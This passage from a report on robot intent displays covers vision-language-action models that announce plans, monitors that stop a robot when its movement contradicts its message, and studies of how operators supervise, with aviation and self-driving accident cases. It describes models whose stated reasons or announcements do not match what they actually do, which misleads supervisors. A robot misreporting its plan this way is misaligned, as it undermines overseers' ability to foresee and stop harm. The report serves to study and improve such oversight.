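If the robot gives no notice, the operator knows she doesn't know its route, and she can keep people out of both aisles. If the screen shows "Turning into aisle 6", she may move her two colleagues into aisle 7. If the robot then turns into aisle 7, she has to notice that the message was wrong before she can react, which leaves her less time to stop it. The false message therefore makes an accident more likely than no message would. Fluent wording adds to the risk, because a garbled message would have made her suspicious. Earlier experiments found that people couldn't reliably spot invented facts in fluent explanations.

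Whether to show an unreliable message depends on how often it is right and on the cost of an error. Suppose each true announcement is worth *b* to the operator and each false one costs her *c*, both compared with silence. If a share *p* of announcements is true, showing them is worthwhile when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

In the first set of scenes, AutoVLA's announcements were right 187 times and wrong 15 times. At that rate, silence is better only if a false announcement does more than 12 times as much harm as a true one does good. Alpamayo-1.5 was right 71 times and wrong 84 times, so silence is better once the harm exceeds 0.85 times the benefit. On a route past pedestrians, the harm could easily be 100 times the benefit, and then even AutoVLA's 93% accuracy would be too low to justify making announcements.

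This assumes that the operator believes every message. If she knew how often the messages were wrong, she could rely on them less, but she would then have to watch the robot nearly as closely as before.

### Executing only what the robot announced

One remedy is for the robot to announce its next step first and then choose a movement that matches. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that writes the next step of its plan, such as picking up the soup. The software generates up to ten candidate movements, simulates each one, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the final image matches the text. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes. The text therefore helps determine the movement, whatever happens inside the network, because the software rejects movements that don't match it.

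The method raised success rates, mostly in unfamiliar conditions. On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. With a new camera angle and background, it succeeded only 45% of the time, but that was over 17 percentage points better than the next best method. With ten candidates, the process took about a third of a second, which is short compared with a five-second lead time.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on simulation. The experiments ran in a simulator, so the software could predict outcomes by running copies of the same simulated world. In a warehouse, it would need a digital copy of the building or a learned model of how things move, and either could be wrong. The vision-language model also makes mistakes, especially about fine contact between gripper and object. Sometimes none of the candidate actions fits, and the robot should then stop and report that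 it can't carry out the step. If the text names the wrong box, the filter will make the robot more likely to fetch that box.

Wu and colleagues count any failure to achieve the stated outcome as a lack of faithfulness, even if the cause is clumsiness. An operator should distinguish clumsiness from a misleading message. According to UA.News, humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate, so they still failed occasionally. A robot that announces "Fitting the part" and then drops it has failed at the job, but its message accurately described its plan.

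Developers can also train a model to keep its text and movement consistent. Training it only to drive better doesn't reliably improve that consistency. When Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, the paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained their own driving model with a critic, a second model that checks five links between the camera image, the written reasoning and the path. The share of outputs that passed all five checks rose from 28% to 61%, compared with 43% after training on path accuracy alone. However, the average path error was about 4% larger than after training on path accuracy alone. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, also uses reinforcement learning to improve consistency.

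This kind of training reduces mismatches, but the reasons the robot gives can still be false. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write text that matches its action perfectly and still compute the action in another way. *ARC* reports that training on text organised around causes and effects made the action part of the model attend more to the reasoning. This is encouraging, but the surest test is still to change the text and see what the robot does.

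### Stopping when the movement and the message disagree

A separate monitor can compare the robot's movement with its announcement and stop it if they differ. For a wheeled robot this needs little more than the announced route and the robot's position. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor reacts when the robot is 0.5 metres off its route, takes 0.1 seconds to send the stop order, and brakes the robot evenly from 1.5 metres per second in 0.7 seconds. If the robot is heading straight away from its route, it will stop at about

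0.5 m + 0.15 m + 0.53 m = 1.2 m

from where it should be. That would keep it from going far into the wrong aisle, but it wouldn't protect someone standing at the entrance. A tighter limit would stop it sooner, but also whenever it steered round a trolley.

A monitor that checks the robot's movements against its announcements is useful only if the announcements are usually right. In Karnik and colleagues' trials, DeepThinkVLA announced a grasp or release before 81% of its bursts of movement, and the fingers moved the opposite way after 14.9% of those announcements. A monitor that stopped the robot at every such mismatch would do so three or four times in a task of 300 steps, or 30 bursts. Yet the robot completed 79% of its tasks without that help. Hiding the text from operators would make more sense than repeatedly stopping the robot for contradicting it.

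Another kind of monitor checks the text against the scene rather than against the movement. Karnik and colleagues built one that agreed with an AI judge's verdict on the reasoning 85% to 89% of the time. For Alpamayo-1.5 it caught 86% of the faulty reasoning, but it flagged 29% of all the texts, far too many to send to a supervisor. They used it mainly to steer the model towards better text, which added about 81% to the computing time. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar check, in which each step of the reasoning must have visual support before the model may continue.

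A check of this kind could catch a robot calling a sheet of plastic a "pallet", but it can't make the robot act on the correction. When Karnik and colleagues' software raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what the robot was holding from 69% to 90%, the robot's success rate stayed at about 78%.

### Announcing changes of plan

Announcing every replan deals with outdated messages, provided that the software can tell what counts as a change. DeepThinkVLA writes new text every ten steps, which is too much to show the operator in full. CoTinyVLA is more useful here because it separates the plan for the whole task from the notes between movements, so a display could show only the plan. But it writes the plan only once. If the robot ends up doing something else, the displayed plan will be out of date, and the software would have to compare it with the later notes to detect the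 change.

In the Gemini systems, the natural time to announce an action is when the planning model issues its next instruction. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This could give the operator some advance notice, if the developer uses the time for that and not just to remove pauses. The same article reports that the model detects when an action ends with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size would take up about a fifth of a five-second warning.

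### Confidence and records

A robot could show how likely it is to do what it has announced. A percentage that a language model writes into its own message is a poor source, because it is just more text and nobody has tested whether it matches the movement. Wu and colleagues' method suggests using the share of candidate movements that match the announcement instead. If the robot announces aisle 6 and nine of ten candidate movements lead there, the announcement is probably safe to show, but if only four do, the robot should ask before it sets off. Google DeepMind has a benchmark for part of this, which measures whether its planning model asks for human help when uncertain.

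The manufacturer can also have the robot log each announcement, along with the time, the version of the plan, the sensor data and what the robot then did. After some weeks, the log will show how often the robot did turn after announcing "Turning into aisle 6", and whether the failures were mismatches or unannounced replans. A few dozen correct announcements prove little, because it takes about 300 without a mismatch to be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The count has to start again after a software update that changes the model.

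A log can't expose a false reason, because it would show both the pallet and the detour even if the pallet hadn't caused the detour. To test the reason, an engineer has to replay the recorded scene with the pallet erased from the camera images and see whether the robot still chooses aisle 6. Manalu and colleagues prepared more than 400 such cases for three driving models, each time erasing an object that the model had given as a reason. The models then wrote new text that no longer treated the object as present, but their new paths did not always match that text.

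## Does seeing the plan help people supervise?

Seeing a machine's plan and its reasons usually helps people accept its good proposals and reject its bad ones, and in most experiments it has not made their work noticeably harder. The evidence is weaker for people who watch a machine that acts without waiting for approval, which is closer to what many robot supervisors do. Extra information has also sometimes made people's decisions worse.

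### Five steps to a correct intervention

Suppose the robot plans to enter aisle 6 while two colleagues are restocking it, and a stack of boxes hides them from the robot's sensors. To prevent an accident, the supervisor has to complete five steps.

| Step | In the warehouse | What an intent display can add | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The robot has changed its route | A tone or a highlighted line | Looking up from other work |
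| Understand | A pallet blocks aisle 4 | The reason | Checking that the pallet is real |
| Foresee | The robot will meet two people in aisle 6 | The route and the time of the turn | Knowing where her colleagues are |
| Judge | Stopping it is better than letting it go on | Expected results and uncertainty | Weighing these against what she knows |
| Intervene | She presses "stop" | Lead time, and a button next to the plan | Pressing it in time |

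A display probably helps most with foresight, because the supervisor has no other way to see a plan that exists only in the robot's software. But the intervention fails if any step fails. In an invented example, she manages each of the other four steps 90% of the time, and all the steps are independent. If she foresees the danger 60% of the time, she prevents 39% of such accidents (0.9⁴ × 0.6). If a display let her foresee it 95% of the time, she would prevent 62%, and even with perfect foresight she would prevent only 66%.

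### Approval, veto or exceptions

How much a display helps also depends on what happens if the supervisor does nothing. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, summarise a ten-level scale of automation that other researchers published in 2000. At the bottom the machine offers no help, and at the top it ignores people altogether. Three of the levels between correspond to practical ways of supervising a robot:

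- approval, in which the robot acts only after the supervisor agrees;
- veto, in which it acts unless she objects within a set time;
- exceptions, in which it acts by itself and alerts her only when its software decides that she should know.

If the operator has gone to fetch a colleague, a robot that needs approval waits for her. Under the other two schemes the robot carries on, and under the exceptions scheme she may never learn that there was a decision to make.

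Approval is therefore the safest of the three when the operator is absent, but it takes the most time. Twelve robots that each announce an action every 30 seconds produce 1,440 plans an hour. An operator needs 4 seconds to notice a message, read it and decide, as in the earlier lead-time calculation, so she can check at most 900 plans an hour. Assume that 1% of the plans are bad, or about 14 an hour, and that the exceptions software flags 5% of all plans.

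| Scheme | Plans she checks per hour | Effect on the robots | Bad plans she has a chance to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 900 | They do 900 actions instead of 1,440 | All of those proposed |
| Veto | 900 | None, unless she objects | At most 63% |
| Exceptions | 72 | None, unless flagged | Only those that the software flags |

The 72 exceptions take her less than five minutes. If the software flagged 63% of the bad plans, she would have the chance to catch as many as under the veto scheme while reading a twelfth as much. The software could plausibly flag that share of the problems that the robot can measure, such as a narrow gap or an old map. It is much less likely to flag the colleagues behind the boxes, because it registers aisle 6 as clear.

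The veto window also needs to be longer when an operator supervises several robots. Five seconds is the minimum if she is attending to only one, but she needs 13 seconds for a plan with two others ahead of it in her queue.

No experiment seems to have directly compared the three schemes for robot supervision, so a designer has to choose based on the likely harm. Approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as lowering a heavy load near people. Exceptions suit ordinary driving, if the robot has its own protection against collisions and waits for an answer after it flags a plan. A veto is a middle option, and suits a supervisor with few enough robots to read every plan.

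Approving a whole job in advance takes less time than approving each action. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this in which the user types an order such as "Clean up the table by putting everything in the box", and a language model turns it into a list of actions for a two-armed robot. Before running the plan on the real robot, the user can expand each action into smaller steps, play them in a physics simulation and edit them. The simulation models how objects move, so it can show that a bowl dropped at the edge of the box will fall outside it.

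Thirty-five people used three versions of the system for a kitchen task. They reported feeling more in control with the full system than with a version that hid the plan, and they found the robot more transparent. These opinions don't show that people caught more errors. Approval in advance also can't account for later changes, such as colleagues starting to restock aisle 6 after a supervisor has approved a route through it.

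### What the three-level model predicts

Many experiments on showing plans to supervisors draw on the three-level transparency model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. The levels cover a machine's plans, its reasons, and the expected results with their uncertainty.

The model's purpose is to help people use a machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues sort the possible outcomes roughly as follows:

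| | The plan is good | The plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | Correct use | Over-reliance |
| She rejects it | Unnecessary intervention | Correct rejection |

They add a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. Ordering the robot to stop avoids this mistake, but giving it a new route might not.

A supervisor over-relies on a robot when she accepts a plan she should have questioned or stopped, so agreement alone doesn't show over-reliance. Chen and colleagues distinguish between how many sources a person consults and whether she then follows the machine. A supervisor who checks the camera, remembers the restocking schedule and then lets the robot proceed has complied with its plan but has hardly relied on it.

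### The experiments of 2016 to 2020

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the results most favourable to the model. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles in simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and offered a second as an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

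The simplest display showed only the basic plans. The next added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and its suitability for the job, and the last added uncertainties, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the results for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. The first row of this table is calculated from those figures.

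| Display | Accepted a good plan | Rejected a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who always took the agent's first choice would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. Participants' accuracy, weighted in the same way, was about 68% when they saw only the plans, 80% when they also saw the reasons and 86% when they saw the uncertainty as well. Seeing the uncertainty hardly affected how often they accepted good plans, but it made them question bad ones more often. Their workload and response time did not rise.

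The conditions favored the display, however. The information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong, whereas a robot's stated reasons may be false. Participants also had messages that contradicted the bad plans, so they could find the error by comparing the two. The agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which is often enough to keep people alert. Even so, participants accepted 19% of the bad plans with the fullest display.

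*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task, in which participants defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. There were again three displays: the first showed basic information, the second added reasons, and the third added uncertainty. With the fuller displays, people performed better and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. They didn't report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. Together with Mercado and colleagues' results, this suggests that transparency may be more likely to slow people down than to make the work feel harder.

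In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues reported that showing people uncertainty could reduce both trust and perceived usability. According to Bhaskara, the team's display showed what was unknown together with what the agent assumed, for example that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent assumed it would be short. This is a good form for a robot's message because the supervisor may know whether the assumption is true, in which case lower trust in that plan is a benefit.

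### When one more line made things worse

Wright and colleagues found that when a software agent gave a reason for its suggestions, adding a further detail could undo much of the benefit. Sixty people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from a commander. Over three missions, the agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. The participants saw hazards on the current route but not on the alternative.

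Each group of 20 saw one kind of message. In the shortest, the agent only recommended a change of route. The next added a reason, such as dense fog, and the longest also gave the age of the report, such as one, four or six hours. Wright, Chen and colleagues had already reported in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (2016) that performance fell when people saw more of the reasoning, and the 2017 report gives the figures.

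| Message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of route | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Change and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Change, reason and age of the report | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

When suggestions came without a reason, people accepted more than half of the wrong ones, no better than chance. Giving a reason cut this to about a fifth, but adding the age of the report raised it again to 44%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the differences in total correct decisions were not. Giving a reason did not significantly increase rejections of good suggestions.

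The group that made the fewest wrong acceptances also gave the lowest scores for trust and usability. A manufacturer that used a satisfaction survey to choose among these displays would have rejected the one with the fewest wrong acceptances.

The harm has two possible explanations. The longest message may have been too much to take in while people were also looking for threats. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) favoured this explanation after analysing eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, though they left open whether the amount or the type of information caused the problem. The other possible explanation is that the age of a report is ambiguous. Nobody can tell from "6 hours" whether the fog has lifted, and someone who is unsure may simply follow the agent. Ambiguity seems the more likely cause, because the message grew by only a few words.

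This is a warning about messages such as "Last scan: 10 minutes ago". The age of a scan helps the supervisor only if she knows how quickly aisles fill up and can act on the information. "Aisle 6 not checked for 10 minutes. View camera?" contains the same fact and also lets her check the aisle.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues showed people the hazards on both routes. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often people wrongly accepted its suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Presumably people who could see the fog needed a message about it less. A supervisor with a live map of people and pallets may need fewer reasons than one who sees only a list of robots.

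### Does the benefit extend to machines that act by themselves?

The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gives a broader picture than these few experiments. The reviewers searched for studies in safety-critical fields up to January 2021. Of 1,714 results, 17 papers met their criteria, and they grouped these papers by what the person had to do.

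| Task | Papers | Performance with more transparency | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | More correct decisions; mixed effects on speed | No change |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better, with one clear exception | Mostly the same or lower |
| Only watch | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed |

Workload rose in only two of the 17 papers in the review, which largely answers the objection that plans and reasons will overload people. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols. In the other, participants had more text to read and rated the work as more physically demanding. Workload fell in several experiments, perhaps because people no longer had to work out for themselves what the machine was doing.

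The exception among the supervision studies is worrying because it used professionals and a machine that largely ran by itself. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed control-room operators in a nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and showing its activity beside those components on the operators' screens helped the operators. In the third, an automatic system carried out whole procedures, such as starting up the plant, and separate screens listed what it had done and would do next. Those screens did not change workload or situation awareness, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant with them than without them.

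Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. A warehouse supervisor with a map on one screen and a list of plans on another could have the same problem. Drawing each robot's planned route on the map she already uses would avoid it, though the experiments don't separate the effect of where the information appears from the effect of the type of automation.

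The review gives no estimate of the average effect size because the papers reported their statistics too inconsistently to combine. More than half of the 17 papers concerned military tasks, 12 used people without experience in the job, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The comparison between tasks is also indirect, since no experiment tested the same display in all three.

Van de Merwe later tested experienced navigators in the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The 34 navigators supervised simulated ships that avoided collisions by themselves, using a display that showed, in layers, how the system had reached its decisions. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their workload. This makes the nuclear result look less like a general rule about autonomous machines. One difference may be that Van de Merwe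 first studied which information navigators need, then designed the display around it.

How much of its plan a robot should show probably depends on the operator's experience. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) argues that people who don't know a task well need more of a machine's reasons and forecasts, because they can't supply them from memory. It recommends systems that assess a user's expertise and adjust the detail. This is sensible in principle, but novices are also the most likely to struggle with an ambiguous detail, so the extra explanation shouldn't consist of more raw data.

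### When novices and experts step in

In the tunnel experiment in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, all 27 participants saw the robot's planned path on a 3D map, together with camera images and status messages. Eleven were novices, 11 had some experience and five had a lot. The study shows how people behave when a plan is on the screen, but it can't show whether displaying the path helped, because everyone saw it.

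The study suggests that people paid more attention to the robot's current problems than to its plan. When asked why they had intervened, they mostly mentioned that the robot had stopped or was retracing its route, how long it had been stuck, or a wall or dead end. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds whenever the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself. The planned path was not among the main reasons the researchers list. People may not use a route on a map to look ahead unless something draws their attention to it, such as a highlight when it changes.

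Experience affected both when people stepped in and where they sent the robot. Experienced participants tended to direct it away from the place where it had failed. In one tunnel, novices often sent it into the narrow passage that was causing the trouble, which is the fifth outcome in Chen and colleagues' scheme. These choices may be why the novices' early interventions did not help.

Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide to which interventions were good. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and the middle group 4.2. A system that adjusted its explanations to a supervisor's confidence would give these novices explanations meant for experts.

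Almost everyone was willing to help if the robot asked. Novices seemed to have the strongest preference for a robot that asks, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and five experienced people are too few to settle the question. The researchers recommend more prompts for novices and fewer interruptions for experts.

When a robot asks for help, the supervisor doesn't have to notice the problem, but the robot can ask only if its software detects one. Late in one tunnel mission, the robot reached a junction and chose a long tunnel that it had already explored over a shorter one that it hadn't. It wasn't stuck, so it had no reason to ask for help. Only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. The study's design may be partly responsible, because each person could intervene only once and the simulation ended when they did, so anyone who intervened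 earlier never saw the junction. Still, having the plan on the screen was not enough to ensure that participants caught the type of error for which a supervisor most needs it.

### Over-reliance on a plausible plan

A displayed plan can also make supervision worse by giving people a ready answer. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people diagnosed faults with an automatic aid. They were faster and more accurate when the aid was right. Their accuracy fell somewhat when it stopped working, and much more when it gave wrong advice.

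According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, participants rejected 81% of bad plans when three in eight plans were bad. If only one plan in 100 were bad, a supervisor would approve dozens of good plans before seeing a bad one, and there is little reason to expect that she would still reject 81% of the bad ones.

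Showing the robot's uncertainty is the remedy with the best evidence, since it led people to reject bad plans more often, by 14 percentage points, in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. It works only if the robot is uncertain when its plan is likely to be wrong and people use the information. The tunnel study cites earlier research by Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored a robot's reported confidence. For novices, a robot that slows down or asks when it is unsure may be safer than one that reports a percentage.

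Another remedy is to have the supervisor predict the route before she sees the plan. The screen could show her the blocked aisle and let her choose which way the robot should go. If she chooses aisle 7 because she remembers the restocking, and the screen then shows a route through aisle 6, she has a reason to check. If she sees the route through aisle 6 first, she may accept the explanation "Aisle 4 blocked" without thinking about the restocking.

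Mercado, Stowers, Wright and their colleagues did not test this remedy, so the case for it is theoretical. If each prediction takes 3 seconds, predicting all 900 plans that one person could check in an hour would add 45 minutes. A supervisor who is asked too often will probably also learn to click on the usual route without thinking. Asking for predictions therefore makes more sense for the few plans that could hurt someone, or during training.

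The supervisor's prediction will help only if she knows something the robot doesn't. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, that knowledge came from intelligence reports and the commander. In the warehouse, it might come from a restocking schedule, a phone call or a second camera. A supervisor who sees only the robot's sensor data can check its reasoning, but she usually won't notice what the sensors missed.

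### Long, quiet watches

Too little work can be as bad for a supervisor as too much. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes research in which people perform best at a moderate workload. When a task demands very little, they get bored, their attention drops and they make more errors.

A serious objection to supervising by exceptions is that better software leaves the supervisor with less to do between decisions. Software that flags 72 plans an hour gives her something to do every 50 seconds on average. If better software flags only one an hour, she spends nearly the whole hour watching correct plans, then has seconds to find the right robot, read its plan and decide. Asking her to approve every plan would keep her busy, but it would slow the robots and might turn approval into a habit.

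The experiments on transparency provide little evidence about whether seeing the plan helps people supervise real work. In Wright and colleagues' study, each mission lasted about 30 minutes, and a message arrived roughly every 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and once they did, the simulation paused until they decided. Few real jobs stop while the supervisor thinks, and a quiet night shift lasts much longer than these missions.

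The most promising approach is to stop relying on the supervisor's continuous attention. The robot can alert her loudly, wait in a safe place until she answers, and give her a short summary of the situation along with the plan. She can then do other useful work between alerts. This doesn't help with bad plans that the software fails to flag, so the robot still needs sensors and brakes that protect people whether or not she is watching.

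### How many robots can one person supervise?

The number of robots that one person can handle is called their "fan-out". A simple formula estimates it:

fan-out = time a robot can be left alone / time each interaction takes + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots she can attend to while one robot works unattended, and the 1 is that robot itself. Suppose a robot can run for 110 seconds before it needs her, and each interaction takes 10 seconds. She can then supervise

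110 / 10 + 1 = 12 robots.

Now the manufacturer adds the reason and the uncertainty to each plan, which takes her 2.5 seconds to read. If nothing else changes, each interaction takes 12.5 seconds and the fan-out falls to

110 / 12.5 + 1 = 9.8,

or nine whole robots. By this measure, a display that nobody finds tiring has cost the company a quarter of her capacity. This is why the slower responses in Stowers and colleagues' experiment matter, even though workload did not rise significantly.

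The display could make up for the 2.5 seconds it adds in two ways. It could let the operator correct problems earlier. If each robot could then run for 137.5 seconds before it needed her again, the fan-out would return to 12. The display could also shorten the interaction. Suppose she spent 4 of the original 10 seconds working out why the robot had stopped, and the display makes this unnecessary. The interaction then takes 8.5 seconds (10 + 2.5 − 4), and the fan-out rises to 13.9. So the company needs to measure the whole interaction, from alert to correct response, with and without the display.

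The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the robots need her one after another. At a fan-out of 12, she has no spare time. If each of the 12 robots instead needs her at random for 10 seconds out of every 120, two or more will need her at the same moment about 26% of the time, even before any queue builds up. With six robots, the figure is about 8%. The formula also counts a quick wrong answer as a success and leaves out the time she needs to remember what each robot was doing.

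## What do accidents and working systems show?

Accident investigations show that people supervising an automated machine can misjudge what it will do next, even with a display in front of them, and that these misjudgements can contribute to deaths. The investigations can't establish how many deaths a better display would have prevented. Two examples with detailed official investigations are an airliner crash in 2013 and a self-driving test car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018. Before either accident, researchers had recorded the same kind of confusion on ordinary flights that ended safely.

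### Three questions from the cockpit

Since the 1980s, many airline pilots have used a flight management system, a computer that flies the route they enter at the heights and speeds they set. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload and errors. About 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the 757.

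Wiener summed up his results as the three questions pilots most often asked about the automation: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The EU's clause on planned actions, written more than 30 years later, addresses similar questions with the phrase "what it is going to do and why".

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked pilots of another Boeing, the 737-300, to describe specific surprises. In 25 reports, pilots couldn't picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Another 28 reports were about mode changes that no pilot had ordered. For example, if the airspeed strayed too far while the system was holding a chosen rate of descent, the system switched to another mode, and the rate could then change dramatically.

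In one incident, the display showed the crew where the descent would begin but not the condition on which it depended. The aircraft flew past that point without descending because air traffic control had told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not corrected the cruising altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

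Sarter and Woods blame such surprises partly on weak feedback and partly on pilots' incomplete understanding of the system. The information was usually in the cockpit, but pilots had to collect it from several displays and pages and combine it, often during a busy climb or descent. The researchers also watched ten crews train for the 737-300 in a simulator. The crews learned the standard tasks quickly, but in the last sessions many pilots still had trouble with complex or unfamiliar situations, which a clearer screen would have only partly solved.

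The survey is a better guide to the kinds of surprise than to how common they are. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. The survey's advantage is that it includes surprises that did no harm. Sarter and Woods point out that the incident reports other researchers had analysed covered only events serious enough to threaten safety.

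### What a mode display leaves out

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and how. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that every added mode gives the person in charge more to know and keep track of. Airliners therefore have a mode display in front of each pilot. It names the active modes and some that are armed and waiting to take over. It doesn't explain what a mode does, what it has stopped doing or what would make it change, so the pilot has to remember all that.

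On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just before the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls had nearly 9,800 flying hours but only 43 in a 777, according to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*. An instructor sat beside him and a third pilot was observing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives this sequence:

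1. The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected a mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The automation began to climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude he had set.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine thrust to control speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed.
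3. The aircraft descended with its engines idling, and its speed fell below the 137 knots selected for landing.
4. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD, although the mode display signaled it for 10 seconds. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports two NTSB investigators' explanation. The instructor was busy with the wing flaps when the captain selected the first mode, and the captain didn't call out his selection, even though the airline's procedures required it. The crew also believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they had less reason to look at the display.

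A pilot could have read the display correctly and still expected the aircraft to keep its speed from falling too low. Cox, one of those investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the word HOLD appeared in green, and that many of the 777 pilots they interviewed did not realise what it could imply. The 777 normally switches the autothrottle back on if the speed falls too low, but not in HOLD. Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception, and the airline's training slides left it out. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the captain told investigators he was "astonished" at how far the aircraft had let the speed drop.

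A message such as "Autothrottle will not hold 137 knots" would have stated the consequence instead of the mode's name. The NTSB did not propose that wording, but it asked the US aviation regulator to review how the 777 controls speed and to help manufacturers make such interfaces more intuitive. Suppose a technician overrides a warehouse robot's speed by hand, and this also turns off its automatic slowing at corners. The message "MANUAL SPEED" would be accurate, but "Will not slow at corners" would warn her of the consequence before the robot reaches the next corner.

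According to Cox, 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and someone adding thrust. That is several times the lead time a person needs to stop a robot, so lack of time was not the main problem. The day was clear, and the crew could have seen from the airspeed indicators and the lights beside the runway that they were slow and low. Rosenkrans reports that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the captain at least 24. People check something less often when they trust a machine to control it, so a more informative line on the same panel might also have gone unread. A sound might have alerted the crew sooner. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but it was designed for cruising flight, and the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) warns that such alerts may be ineffective during an approach.

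The NTSB gave the probable cause as four failures by the crew: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. It listed the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in manuals and training as a contributing factor, along with poor communication, gaps in the captain's training, weak supervision by the instructor and fatigue. These findings suggest that the display should have stated the consequence of HOLD, but the NTSB did not state this itself.

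### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. A supervisor sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the automation, and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the supervisor.

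| Time before impact | What the software registered and planned | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down; no alert |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle; no collision predicted | Looking down; no alert |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it to the right | Looking down; no alert |
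| 1.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer round it; one-second delay on braking begins | Looks up about now; no alert |
| 0.2 s | Delay ends; plan to slow down gradually | Alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | Car travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

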